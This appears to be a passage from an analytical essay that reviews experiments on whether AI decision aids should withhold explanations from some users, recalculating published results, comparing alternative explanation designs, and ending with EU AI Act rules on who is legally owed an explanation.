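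The image task, however, favoured selection by case, because the researchers had deliberately degraded pictures of some animals for the AI and pictures of others for the human labellers. The best source of advice therefore depended heavily on the animal. The exam questions are a better test of differences between people, because someone who knows biology but not foreign policy might want the language model only for foreign policy.

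Modiste needs the right answer after each decision, which limits it to work with fast feedback. Srinivasan and Thomason also object that it assumes people will keep responding to each kind of support in the same way. A doctor whom the AI has just misled may ignore its next recommendation, even if she has done well with them before.

### Testing the explanation by itself

None of these experiments isolates the effect of withholding explanations from a particular type of user. Srinivasan and Thomason kept the recommendation and varied the explanation, but they based this on the moment rather than the type of user, so the same doctor might get an explanation on one case and none on the next. The other systems adapted at least partly to the user, but none varied only whether a recommendation came with an explanation.

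Modiste could offer that choice with little modification, since it allows a "form of support" to be any combination of a prediction and other information. But a system that picks whatever seems to work would not by itself show why it worked. To find out why, researchers would need to classify people by need for cognition or past overreliance, then randomly show half of each group the explanation and half only the recommendation. Both halves would have to wait equally long before answering, and the AI could not have access to information about when it was wrong.

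Even a clear result in favour of the bare recommendation would settle only part of premise 3, because counter-explanations might still work better.

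## Withholding explanations by skill: the medical students experiment

The experiment by Khanna and colleagues comes closest to that test. They randomly chose which medical students would see explanations, showed everyone the AI's recommendation, and afterwards compared students by skill. They conclude that medical software should show explanations only to the less skilled half of its users. But explaining to everyone scores higher than this policy when their welfare formula is applied consistently.

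### The experiment

The 257 students were in their fourth to sixth year at a medical school in Wuhan. Each worked through 15 prescribing cases from a bank of 817 that Chinese medical schools and examiners use. GPT-4o answered 73.4% of the whole bank correctly, while the students' baseline was 61.7%.

For each case, students divided 100% among five options by how likely they thought each was to be right. Then they saw the AI's advice and divided the 100% again. The more they put on the right answer, the more they earned and the more the researchers donated to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease. About half the students saw an explanation with the advice. Separately, about half saw a single recommendation and the rest saw percentages.

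"Accuracy" here means the percentage that students put on the right answer, averaged over all their decisions.

| | No explanation | Explanation | Effect of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

The AI was right 73% of the time, so explanations helped by 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points on average.

The evidence of harm is weaker than the paper's total of 3,855 decisions suggests. The published totals imply that each student saw 11 right recommendations and four wrong ones. If all the students had the same 15 cases, as the description suggests, the 4.9-point loss comes from only four wrong recommendations, and one unusually convincing explanation could account for much of it. The published standard errors allow for differences between students but not between cases.

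Explanations mattered most when the student and the AI disagreed. When the student's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, adding an explanation cut final accuracy from 35.7% to 21.3%. When the student's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, an explanation raised final accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4%. The two effects are almost the same size, but the published averages imply that the second situation was much more common, at about 30% of decisions compared with 8%.

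So explanations helped largely because the AI was more accurate than the students, a problem Bansal and colleagues had pointed out in earlier experiments. The students became more like Doctor A, who accepts nearly everything the AI suggests, and doing so improved their results with this AI.

Khanna and colleagues had expected percentages to make students more cautious about explained advice. Instead, when the advice was wrong, explaining it lowered scores by 6.6 points if it came as percentages and 3.1 points if it came as a single recommendation. The researchers suggest that an explanation turns an uncertain signal into a convincing story, but the gap between the two losses is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Percentages did help when there was no explanation. Students who saw them scored 18.2% on the AI's errors, compared with 10.4% for those who saw a single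 recommendation. But they also followed good advice less, and the most accurate group overall saw a single recommendation with an explanation.

### Why explanations strengthen good and bad advice alike

Khanna and colleagues assume that explanations are equally persuasive whether the AI is right or wrong. They build this into Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. With five options, their model simplifies to

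new odds = old odds × 4μ/(1 − μ) × *k*

The odds are the chance that the AI's choice is right divided by the chance that it isn't. μ is the AI's accuracy. The last term, *k*, is the extra weight an explanation gives the advice, and it equals 1 when there is no explanation.

Suppose a student gives fenofibrate a 30% chance, or odds of 0.43, and the AI then recommends it. If the AI is right 73% of the time, its advice should multiply those odds by 4μ/(1 − μ) = 10.8, which raises them to 4.6 and makes the student 82% sure. If a fluent explanation doubles the weight of the advice, the odds become 9.3 and the student is 90% sure. *k* does not depend on whether fenofibrate is the right drug, so the student would be just as overconfident in it when the patient needs atorvastatin.

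The researchers also used the formula in reverse, estimating how accurate students seemed to think the AI was from how far they changed their minds. With explanations, students behaved as if the AI were 88.2% accurate on the cases it got right and 79.2% accurate on those it got wrong. In the abstract, the researchers emphasise that the first figure is 15.2 points above the AI's actual accuracy. But students who saw no explanations also trusted the AI too much, with figures of 83.9% and 75.8%, so explanations added only about 4 and 3 points.

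The similar increases fit the model, although the researchers assumed the explanations were equally persuasive without having anyone rate them. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment in which 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays, the content of explanations did affect performance. Explanations with many errors hurt performance when the AI's diagnosis was right, and correct explanations misled people when the diagnosis was wrong. Readers apparently noticed whether an explanation was accurate, but an explanation can describe an X-ray accurately even when the diagnosis is wrong.

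Explanations also increased the Wuhan students' certainty by 3.2 points on the researchers' scale when the AI was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. A doctor who is sure of a wrong answer is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

### Who gained and who lost

Khanna and colleagues split the students at the median, once by skill and once by confidence. They measured skill by the accuracy of students' first answers, and confidence by how heavily those answers favoured particular options.

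| Students | Effect when AI right | Effect when AI wrong | Net effect | Rough standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled, confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 | 2.2 |
| Less skilled, unsure | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 | 1.1 |
| More skilled, confident | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.1 | 1.2 |
| More skilled, unsure | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 | 1.9 |

(The net effects use the paper's weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The paper prints 2.3 in the third row, but its own figures give 2.1. The standard errors in the last column are calculated from the published ones, treating the two effects as independent.)

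If "vulnerable" means less skilled, these results are strong evidence against withholding explanations to protect vulnerable users. Less skilled, confident students gained the most, because explanations led them to give up wrong answers.

These students still accepted bad advice, but their loss looks small because they had little accuracy to lose. When the AI was wrong, they put 8.6% on the right answer without explanations, and explanations cut that by more than two-fifths. Skilled but unsure students lost over half, dropping from 22.4% without explanations to 10.0% with them.

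Only the skilled but unsure group has a net loss, and the loss is too small to distinguish from zero. The paper gives two figures for this group, −0.7 in its results and +1.0 in its discussion, but only −0.7 follows from the formula. Even if these students made up a quarter of the sample, withholding explanations from them alone would raise average accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

Dividing the students more finely, into quarters by skill, gives a similar result. For the top quarter, explanations added 4.2 points when the AI was right and subtracted 10.0 when it was wrong. That works out to a net gain of about 0.4 points, although the paper reports a net loss of 2.0. By the same calculation, all four quarters gained.

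Khanna and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory. The evidence that skill matters is weaker than the evidence that confidence does. In their regression, explanations helped skilled students 3.4 points less overall (standard error 2.0), which is not significant at the 5% level. Among less skilled students, when the AI was right, explanations helped confident students about 10 points more than unsure ones, a significant difference.

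The experiment also measured skill on the same 15 cases used to measure the effect of explanations. A student who made a few lucky first guesses would count as skilled, and would also have more right answers that the AI could lead them to abandon. Part of the apparent difference between skill groups may therefore come from luck. A hospital would have to sort its doctors by their performance on earlier cases, which might predict the effect of explanations less well.

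The researchers reject using confidence to decide who gets explanations, though it would be easier to measure than skill. Explaining only to doctors who feel unsure would help the less skilled among them but might mislead the skilled ones, and it would miss the overconfident beginners who gained most.

### Checking the welfare calculation

To compare policies, Khanna and colleagues use the formula

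*W* = 0.73 × *G* + 0.27 × *L*

where *G* is the effect of explanations when the AI is right and *L* is the effect when it is wrong, which is usually negative. *W* is the average gain in accuracy compared with never explaining.

For less skilled students, the paper puts *G* at 7.6 and *L* at −3.4, which gives about 4.6 points (the paper prints 4.7). It concludes that explaining only to these students is better than explaining to everyone, which gives 3.3 points. But the 4.7 is an average over only the less skilled half of the students, while the 3.3 is an average over all of them. The other half would see no explanations and gain nothing, so the average gain across all students is 4.7 ÷ 2 = 2.35 points.

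Explaining only when the AI is confident has the same problem. The reported gain of 4.4 points applies only to the 52% of cases the rule covers, so the average gain over all cases is about 2.3 points.

| Policy | Published gain | Share of decisions explained | Gain averaged over all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain to everyone | 3.3 | 100% | 3.3 |
| Explain only to the less skilled | 4.7 | 50% | 2.35 |
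| Explain only when the AI is confident | 4.4 | 52% | 2.3 |
| Explain only when the AI is right | 6.3 | 73% | 4.6 |

The last row shows perfect "strategic silence", which the paper also calls the "first-best" policy. Explanations would add 6.3 points in 73% of cases and nothing in the rest, so the overall gain is 0.73 × 6.3 = 4.6 points. The paper reports this gain as 6.3 points, which makes explaining to everyone appear to achieve only 52% of the ideal gain. It actually achieves 71%, while explaining only to the less skilled achieves about 51%.

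This reverses the paper's main policy conclusion. Withholding explanations from the skilled half would lower accuracy by about one point on average, because skilled students as a group also gained from them.

Khanna and colleagues make a separate mistake in their dollar values, which are all too small by a factor of 100. They multiply the gain in accuracy by 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and $11,000 per error. For explaining to everyone, that is 0.033 × 500 million × $11,000, or about $182 billion, but the paper prints $1.82 billion. The corrected total shouldn't be taken as a forecast, since it assumes that doctors everywhere would respond to explanations as these students did on exam questions.

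*AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated and apparently earlier draft by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gave the first-best gain as 4.4 points. That follows the formula, since the draft put the benefit of explaining right advice at 6.0 points and 0.73 × 6.0 is about 4.4. The draft has the same mistake in its dollar values. The paper's preprint page lists only the December 2025 version, with no correction.

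### How accurate the AI needs to be

The same formula gives the accuracy at which explanations start to pay. If the AI is right with probability *a*, explaining to everyone raises average accuracy when

6.3*a* > 4.9(1 − *a*)

which is when *a* is above 4.9 ÷ 11.2, or about 44%. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the gain would be 0.9 × 6.3 − 0.1 × 4.9 = 5.2 points. Even the skilled but unsure students would gain on average once the AI was more than 78% accurate.

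All of this assumes that the effects stay the same as the AI improves, but they may change. People could become less watchful as errors get rarer, and explanations of errors could become more convincing. But students put only 14.3% on the right answer when the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, so explanations could not lower that figure by more than 14.3 points. Even with that maximum loss, explanations from an AI that is 90% accurate would still produce an overall gain of about 4.2 points. The benefit is more likely to shrink, because people who already follow a very accurate AI don't need much persuading.

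The 44% threshold also applies to withholding by case: hiding an explanation helps only when the AI's answer has less than a 44% chance of being right. The confidence rule falls far short of identifying such cases, because GPT-4o was right in 74.4% of the cases where it was confident, barely more than its 73% overall. The earlier draft reported a much better signal, with the AI confident in 45% of cases and right in 91% of those. Even with that signal, the AI would have been right in nearly 60% of the remaining cases, where explanations would still have added about 1.6 points.

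A defender of withholding could reply that some mistakes matter more than others. The formula treats a lost point of accuracy the same whether a student follows bad advice or ignores good advice. For explanations to do more harm than good, accuracy lost on the AI's errors would have to matter about 3.5 times as much as accuracy gained on its right answers. That could be true of decisions about a drug with deadly side effects, but someone would need to show it for the decision in question.

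### Evidence from practising clinicians

A 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published in the medical journal JAMA, gives some reason to doubt that experienced doctors are better than students at spotting a bad explanation. Michigan Engineering reports that biased AI models seriously reduced clinicians' performance, and that explanations did not help them recover. The explanations showed the AI using irrelevant information, such as low bone density, which an attentive reader could have taken as a warning.

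The skin disease research that MIT IMES described is from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 members of the public to judge whether moles were cancerous, and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose a wider range of skin conditions from photographs. Everyone saw an AI's prediction and confidence level. Some also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

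Written explanations affected the public much as they had affected the Wuhan students. When the AI was right, its prediction alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points, and a prediction with a written explanation raised it by 13.4. When the AI was wrong, the prediction alone lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, and adding a written explanation increased the drop to 21.1. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from the wrong prediction itself, which users would still see if the explanation were withheld. Because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images, people with written explanations improved by 7.7 points overall, compared with 4.8 for people who saw only predictions, though final accuracy did not differ significantly between the types of support.

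The physicians improved most when they saw only the prediction. Their first-choice diagnoses became 25.8 points more accurate, compared with 17.7 points when they also saw a written explanation. This fits Khanna and colleagues' suggestion that explanations help skilled users less, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.27), and its confidence interval runs from a 21-point loss to a 4-point gain with the explanation.

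Wrong AI predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, with or without explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes their expertise as a firewall. But the task was very hard. Without help, physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one has over-relied on the AI, but her accuracy doesn't change.

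Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which allows a fairer comparison. The share of students who were right only when the AI was right was about 7 percentage points higher than the share of physicians. This is still an imperfect measure of deference, because someone who ignores the AI and fails the hardest cases shows the same pattern. When physicians saw the AI's advice before answering, the share with this pattern rose by 19 points among those given written explanations, the largest increase for any type of support.

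Explanations may help physicians in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. With written explanations, physicians who were more confident also tended to be more accurate (*r* = 0.49), while without AI the two were almost unrelated (*r* = 0.08). A doctor whose confidence is a good guide to her accuracy can better judge when to ask for a second opinion.

Results for beginners are mixed. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations reduced their accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. These results are less favourable to explanations than those of the Wuhan experiment, although a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit.

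Withholding the AI's prediction can also affect clinicians differently depending on their training. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compares physicians with advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, who usually have shorter training. AI advice lowered physicians' accuracy by 10 points and advanced practice providers' by 18. When the system withheld predictions it was unsure of, physicians regained 2 points and advanced practice providers regained 13. However, both groups missed more positive cases than clinicians who worked without AI, with false negative rates 10 to 11 points higher. Some may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

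Clinicians often like explanations, but this doesn't show they can use them. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians rated treatment advice as more useful when it came with explanations, and said it gave them more confidence. Their ability to check an explanation depends on their specialty as well as their general skill. Suppose an AI warns that a lung cancer patient is about to lose muscle, and its explanation lists measurements of muscles and organs from a scan. A specialist in medical imaging may be able to judge whether those measurements support the warning. An excellent oncologist may recognise every organ on the list but be unable to judge this, even though she has to explain the warning to the patient. A rule based on overall diagnostic accuracy would treat the two doctors alike.

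## Other ways to deliver explanations

An oncologist who can't judge a list of muscle measurements might do better with no explanation, but a different explanation might also help her. For premise 3 to hold, a recommendation without an explanation has to work better than the best alternative way of explaining it. Some alternatives change what the explanation contains, while others change when it appears or require the user to ask for it.

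The usual design, which gives everyone a full explanation immediately, isn't hard to improve on. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) often didn't read the explanations in detail. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew people's eyes away from the shift plan they were deciding on, but didn't significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they felt. Three participants missed the explanations entirely.

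### Explanations aimed at the user's likely mistake

An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of the AI's choice, including much that the user already knows. A contrastive explanation covers only the differences between the AI's choice and the one the user probably has in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive explanations with questions about exercise. One question was about Natalie, who is 62, retired and not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training for her. The AI suggests pilates, with the explanation that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility.

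To write this, the system has to predict the user's answer. The researchers trained one model on an expert's choices and another on the unaided choices of crowd workers. For each feature of the exercises, such as intensity or flexibility, they then calculated

difference = weight × (fit of the AI's choice − fit of the likely human choice)

The explanation presents positive differences as arguments for the AI's choice and negative ones as concessions, and it leaves out features with no difference. For example, Natalie likes exercising indoors, but the explanation doesn't mention this because both activities usually happen indoors. GPT-4 turned the remaining differences into sentences.

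The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for each fictional person. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with one of the designs below, then five more alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14.

| Design | Correct answers afterwards, without help | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | n/a |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted human answer | 47% | 58% |
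| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the user's own answer, given first | 43% | 59% |

People learned significantly more from contrasts with the predicted answer than from ordinary explanations. While they had the AI's help, they were about as accurate with either kind and accepted just as many wrong suggestions. So contrastive explanations are a good way to teach, at least over a single session, but this experiment gives no reason to expect them to reduce overreliance.

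This may be partly because of how the researchers created the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, it suggested the most common human mistake and contrasted it with an even worse option, so users read a sound argument for preferring one wrong answer to another. A contrast with the right answer might have exposed the error, or it might have persuaded people against the right answer.

The last row of the table suggests that the second danger is real. Asking people for their own answers first was one of the designs that reduced overreliance in the meal experiment, but it didn't help here. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an explanation of why the AI's choice is better than the user's is persuasive enough to cancel the benefit. People given this design also felt less competent, and less connected to the AI, than those given ordinary explanations.

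Need for cognition made no significant difference to how much people learned from contrastive explanations. Open-minded participants scored 52% after contrasts with the predicted answer, compared with 42% for the rest. The researchers take this as a sign that the design helps open-minded people more. But open-minded people may learn more from any explanation, so the researchers would need to compare each group's gain over ordinary explanations.

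### Arguments for and against, without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, computer scientist Tim Miller proposes dropping the recommendation instead. In his approach, which he calls evaluative AI, the system helps rule out unlikely options and the user decides which of the others to explore. A doctor might ask about flu and see which of the patient's symptoms fit it and which don't, then do the same for pneumonia. Miller hopes that people who have to compare evidence won't fix on the machine's first answer.

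Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether the prices of 12 American houses were low, medium or high. They measured how strongly each feature of a house supported a price range with

weight of evidence = log [*P*(feature, given this price range) / *P*(feature, given the other ranges)]

Suppose 40% of high-priced houses have a certain feature, compared with 10% of the rest. The feature's weight is log 4, or about 1.4, which supports a high price. If another feature is half as common among high-priced houses as among the rest, its weight is log 0.5, or about −0.7, which counts against a high price. When all the options are equally likely beforehand, the AI would recommend the one with the highest total weight. A user who adds up the weights can therefore work out the hidden recommendation.

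The AI was wrong about half the houses. Because two of the groups saw no recommendation, the table shows how often people's answers matched the AI's.

| What people saw | Matched the AI when it was wrong | Differed from the AI when it was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and the evidence about it | 74% | 18% | 17.9 minutes |
| The same evidence, with the recommendation hidden | 54% | 41% | 18.6 minutes |
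| Evidence about all three price ranges, no recommendation | 53% | 24% | 18.1 minutes |

Evidence about every option removed much of the overreliance but modestly increased underreliance. It did not significantly change how long people took. People who received this evidence also gave significantly better probability estimates than either of the other groups.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how accurate the AI is. Compared with the standard design, people avoided about 20.6 percentage points of the AI's errors and lost 6.6 points of its right answers. If those effects stayed the same for an AI with accuracy *a*, the design would reduce mistakes only when

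20.6(1 − *a*) > 6.6*a*

or when *a* is below about 76%. The true limit is probably lower, since someone who avoids the AI's wrong price range can still pick another wrong one. There was also no group without AI, so some of the 53% may be mistakes that people would have made anyway.

Evidence can mislead people even without a recommendation. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Everyone chose medium, but the right answer was high.

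Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, got less encouraging results. He gave 375 people in Germany 20 facts about each of four individuals, such as age and education, and asked how likely each was to earn more than the median income. The scores below are the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

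| What people saw | Score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

This is one of the few experiments to compare a bare recommendation with several alternatives, and people given only the recommendation scored highest. The result is weak evidence for withholding explanations, because the differences in score could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.154) and Kornowicz didn't report overreliance. But people given any form of evidence did take significantly longer than people given only a recommendation.

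Hiding the recommendation also didn't make people do all their own thinking. When they described how they had decided, 92% of those without AI mentioned at least one fact about the individuals, compared with 51% to 66% in the groups with AI, including those who saw no recommendation.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. But Kornowicz's participants, who judged only four cases, didn't report significantly more effort with it.

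### Evidence in place of a rationale

A system can also keep its recommendation and replace the paragraph of reasoning with the documents behind it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims to check. One was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false, gave its certainty, and was right on half of them. Two documents were one click away on the same screen. For the windmill claim, one document showed that the original quotation was about badly placed windmills, and that a windmill on a good site might repay the energy within three years.

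One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the third saw neither. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

| Group | Used wrong verdicts | Used right verdicts | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 39% | 76% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 32% | 71% | 55% |
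| No written explanation | 36% | 73% | 83% |

The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts, whether those verdicts were right or wrong. But people without a written explanation were much more likely to open every document. This is some of the best evidence for a mild form of withholding, in which the system omits the written explanation but still provides the sources.

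The experiment can't show that the documents themselves reduced overreliance, because every group had them. The task also favoured them. The researchers had picked short, relevant documents and told participants to treat them as reasonably reliable, so nobody had to search for anything. They also left out who had published each document, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of a respectable source. (Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes the same experiment as a thesis chapter, so it isn't a replication.)

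A probability is an even shorter replacement for a rationale. On Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, students who saw the AI's probabilities recovered from 37.5% of its errors, compared with 16.2% for students who saw written explanations. The students who saw probabilities also agreed with fewer of its right answers, 75.8% compared with 84.2%. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, so they seem to have relied on the AI less overall rather than more selectively.

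### Explanations trimmed to what users find relevant

In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed some of the unhelpful parts of an AI's explanations. The AI judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and highlighted the ten words that had influenced it most. Some of these, such as "this" and "to", gave readers no useful information.

The researchers first asked people which words mattered in a sample of ten reviews. They used the answers to train a small model that predicts which words a reader would find relevant, then greyed out the other highlighted words. The grey words stayed on screen, so users could still see everything that had influenced the AI.

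In the first study, 118 people judged 20 reviews each. Those who saw trimmed explanations had given their own opinions about which words mattered. They found the AI more useful but the work more demanding, and they were no more accurate. In the second study, with 161 people, the opinions came from participants in the first. When each person saw a random selection of reviews, trimming cut overreliance from 44.4% to 31.5% and raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8%, with no effect on time. The published rates imply that people also rejected slightly fewer right answers, about 5% instead of 6%. Few designs in this literature reduce both overreliance and underreliance.

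Trimming seems to have worked because the AI relied more on irrelevant words when it was wrong. In the reviews it got wrong, greying out these words raised the share of highlighted words that supported the right answer from 36% to 44%.

The benefit disappeared, however, when the researchers gave everyone the 20 reviews from the first study, where people's mistakes had clustered on two reviews. The effect may therefore depend heavily on the cases. It also depends on users knowing what is relevant. Most people can tell that the word "this" is uninformative in a film review, but a student who doesn't know which blood test matters might grey out the one that does. Lai and colleagues suggest asking experts or a panel instead, partly because users with more time and knowledge would otherwise get better explanations.

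Shorter explanations can also save time. In *Less or More*, every kind of explanation slowed people down, but structured explanations that were always shown added less than half as much time as unstructured text.

### Explanations on request

Putting an explanation behind a button barely inconveniences users who don't want it. But the design relies on people knowing when they need help, and those who over-rely on an AI may not know.

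*Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) describes a tutoring program that gave students hints, with a button that showed explanations for them. Of 30 students, 24 pressed it at least once. Those 24 looked at the explanations for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint, though times ranged from under a second to over two minutes, and students with a higher need for cognition looked for longer. Some of the other six said the hint was already clear enough, and others hadn't wanted it.

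In that study, students low in conscientiousness tended to learn more with explanations, while conscientious students tended to learn less. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) therefore recruited students low in both conscientiousness and need for cognition, who seemed likely to benefit from explanations but unlikely to ask for them. When these students had to press the button to see an explanation, only 7 of 16 did so, and only three read past the first page.

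For another 20 students, the first page opened automatically, and the program asked them to reconsider if they tried to close it within 27 seconds. Fourteen of them went on to other pages. The group of 20 looked at explanations for 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds in the button group, and learned more. Bahel and colleagues thus helped people with a low need for cognition by showing explanations automatically instead of withholding them. However, the groups were small, and the study measured learning, which can improve without any change in overreliance.

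Other experiments also recorded who opened what.

| What people had to open | How many did |
|---|---|
| Links to websites, in Kim and colleagues' experiment | 119 of 308 clicked at least one |
| Evidence for and against, in Kornowicz's experiment | 57 of 91 opened all of it every time |
| Documents on the same screen, in Warren and colleagues' experiment | 205 of 208 opened at least one |

Convenience probably explains part of the variation, since a document on the same screen is easier to consult than a website. The subject alone doesn't seem to be enough to make people click. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people clicked on only about 7% of links, even for health questions.

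Their own results suggest that the people most at risk of over-relying on the AI are the least likely to look at its evidence. Participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to use its verdicts (*r* = 0.43) and less likely to say that they had used the evidence (*r* = −0.29). The second correlation is fairly weak, but it counts against a design that relies on people to ask for explanations.

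But a low click rate isn't always a failure. Users in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) either ignored a tool for exploring the AI's reasoning or used it heavily. One user tried it on the first few examples to learn how the AI decided, then felt no need for it.

### How withholding compares

The table compares each design with one that shows a recommendation and a full explanation at once. "Unknown" means that none of the experiments discussed so far isolates the effect.

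| Design | Overreliance | Underreliance | Time | Acceptance by users | Can the user inspect the grounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full display | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | Yes |
| On request | Unknown for the explanation alone | Unknown | Unknown with a recommendation on screen | Unknown | Yes, with a click |
| After the user's own answer | Lower in the meal experiment, unchanged with contrastive explanations | Unknown | Unknown | Lower with contrastive explanations | Yes, after answering |
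| Partial display | Lower with greyed-out words on random reviews, higher when users had to fill gaps | Slightly lower with greyed-out words on random reviews | Unchanged with greyed-out words | Better sense of understanding the AI with greyed-out words | Yes if greyed out, only partly if removed |
| Withholding | Lower on some tasks, higher on others | Higher in Kim and colleagues' experiment and on Cohen and colleagues' LSAT questions | Shorter, 41 seconds compared with 57 in Kornowicz's experiment | Clinicians found advice less useful without explanations | No |

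The first two unknowns in the "on request" row matter most for premise 3. In the meal experiment, the button hid both the recommendation and the explanation, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from hiding each. In the tutoring study in *Toward Personalized XAI*, every student saw the hints. The study compared having no explanations with having explanations behind a button, but it measured learning and opinions of the hints, not overreliance. No experiment covered here makes that comparison for written explanations while measuring overreliance, and a designer would need one before choosing to withhold explanations.

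Until someone runs such a study, a button that shows the explanation on request looks like the safer choice for a designer who worries about users with a low need for cognition. If most of these users never press it, they will see roughly what they would see if explanations were withheld, and the few who want to check the AI's reasons still can. Withholding would be better only if explanations misled those few, and if giving them the evidence or a trimmed explanation instead didn't solve the problem.

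## Who is legally owed an explanation

Premise 4 is that nobody has a right to the explanation that the system withholds. Legally, this depends on whom each rule protects and whether it requires someone to show that person the information or only to make it available. Putting an explanation behind a button may therefore satisfy some laws that withholding it completely would break.

People refused credit have a fairly strong legal right to reasons in both the EU and the United States. Doctors and loan officers who use AI to make decisions have weaker claims to an explanation, and the main European ones don't apply yet.

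### The AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, hiring or law enforcement, or because it is part of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. When a doctor consults medical AI software, the deployer is normally her hospital.

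| Article | Whom it protects | What it gives them | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(b) | People vulnerable because of age, disability or social or economic situation | A ban on AI that exploits this and causes significant harm | Yes |
| 13 | Deployers | A system transparent enough to interpret, with instructions | No |
| 14 | People assigned to oversee the system | The means to interpret and override its output, and to stay aware of over-reliance | No |
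| 26 | Overseers and affected persons | Training and support for overseers, and notice to affected persons that AI is in use | No |
| 86 | Affected persons | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Disputable |

The "no" entries are due to the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026. This law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed the start of Articles 13, 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by then.

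The Commission could narrow these duties for medical devices before they take effect. The omnibus allows it to limit Articles 13 and 14 where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

The start date of Article 86 is less certain. The Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 should apply, because Article 86 is outside the chapter that the omnibus postponed, and *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date. But a lender could object that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that the article defining those systems doesn't apply until December 2027.

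The lender could also point to Article 111(2), which exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use when the high-risk rules start, unless the design later changes significantly. Read literally, the exemption covers nearly the whole Act, including Article 86, so a bank that installed its scoring system this year might not owe applicants an explanation under that article until it redesigned the system. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.) An applicant could reply that lawmakers postponed a specific list of duties and left Article 86 off it, though neither reading has been tested.

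### Does every screen need an explanation?

Khanna and colleagues want regulators to relax explanation mandates. The text of the AI Act doesn't require an explanation on every screen. If it did, selective transparency would become illegal for high-risk systems once the postponed duties took effect.

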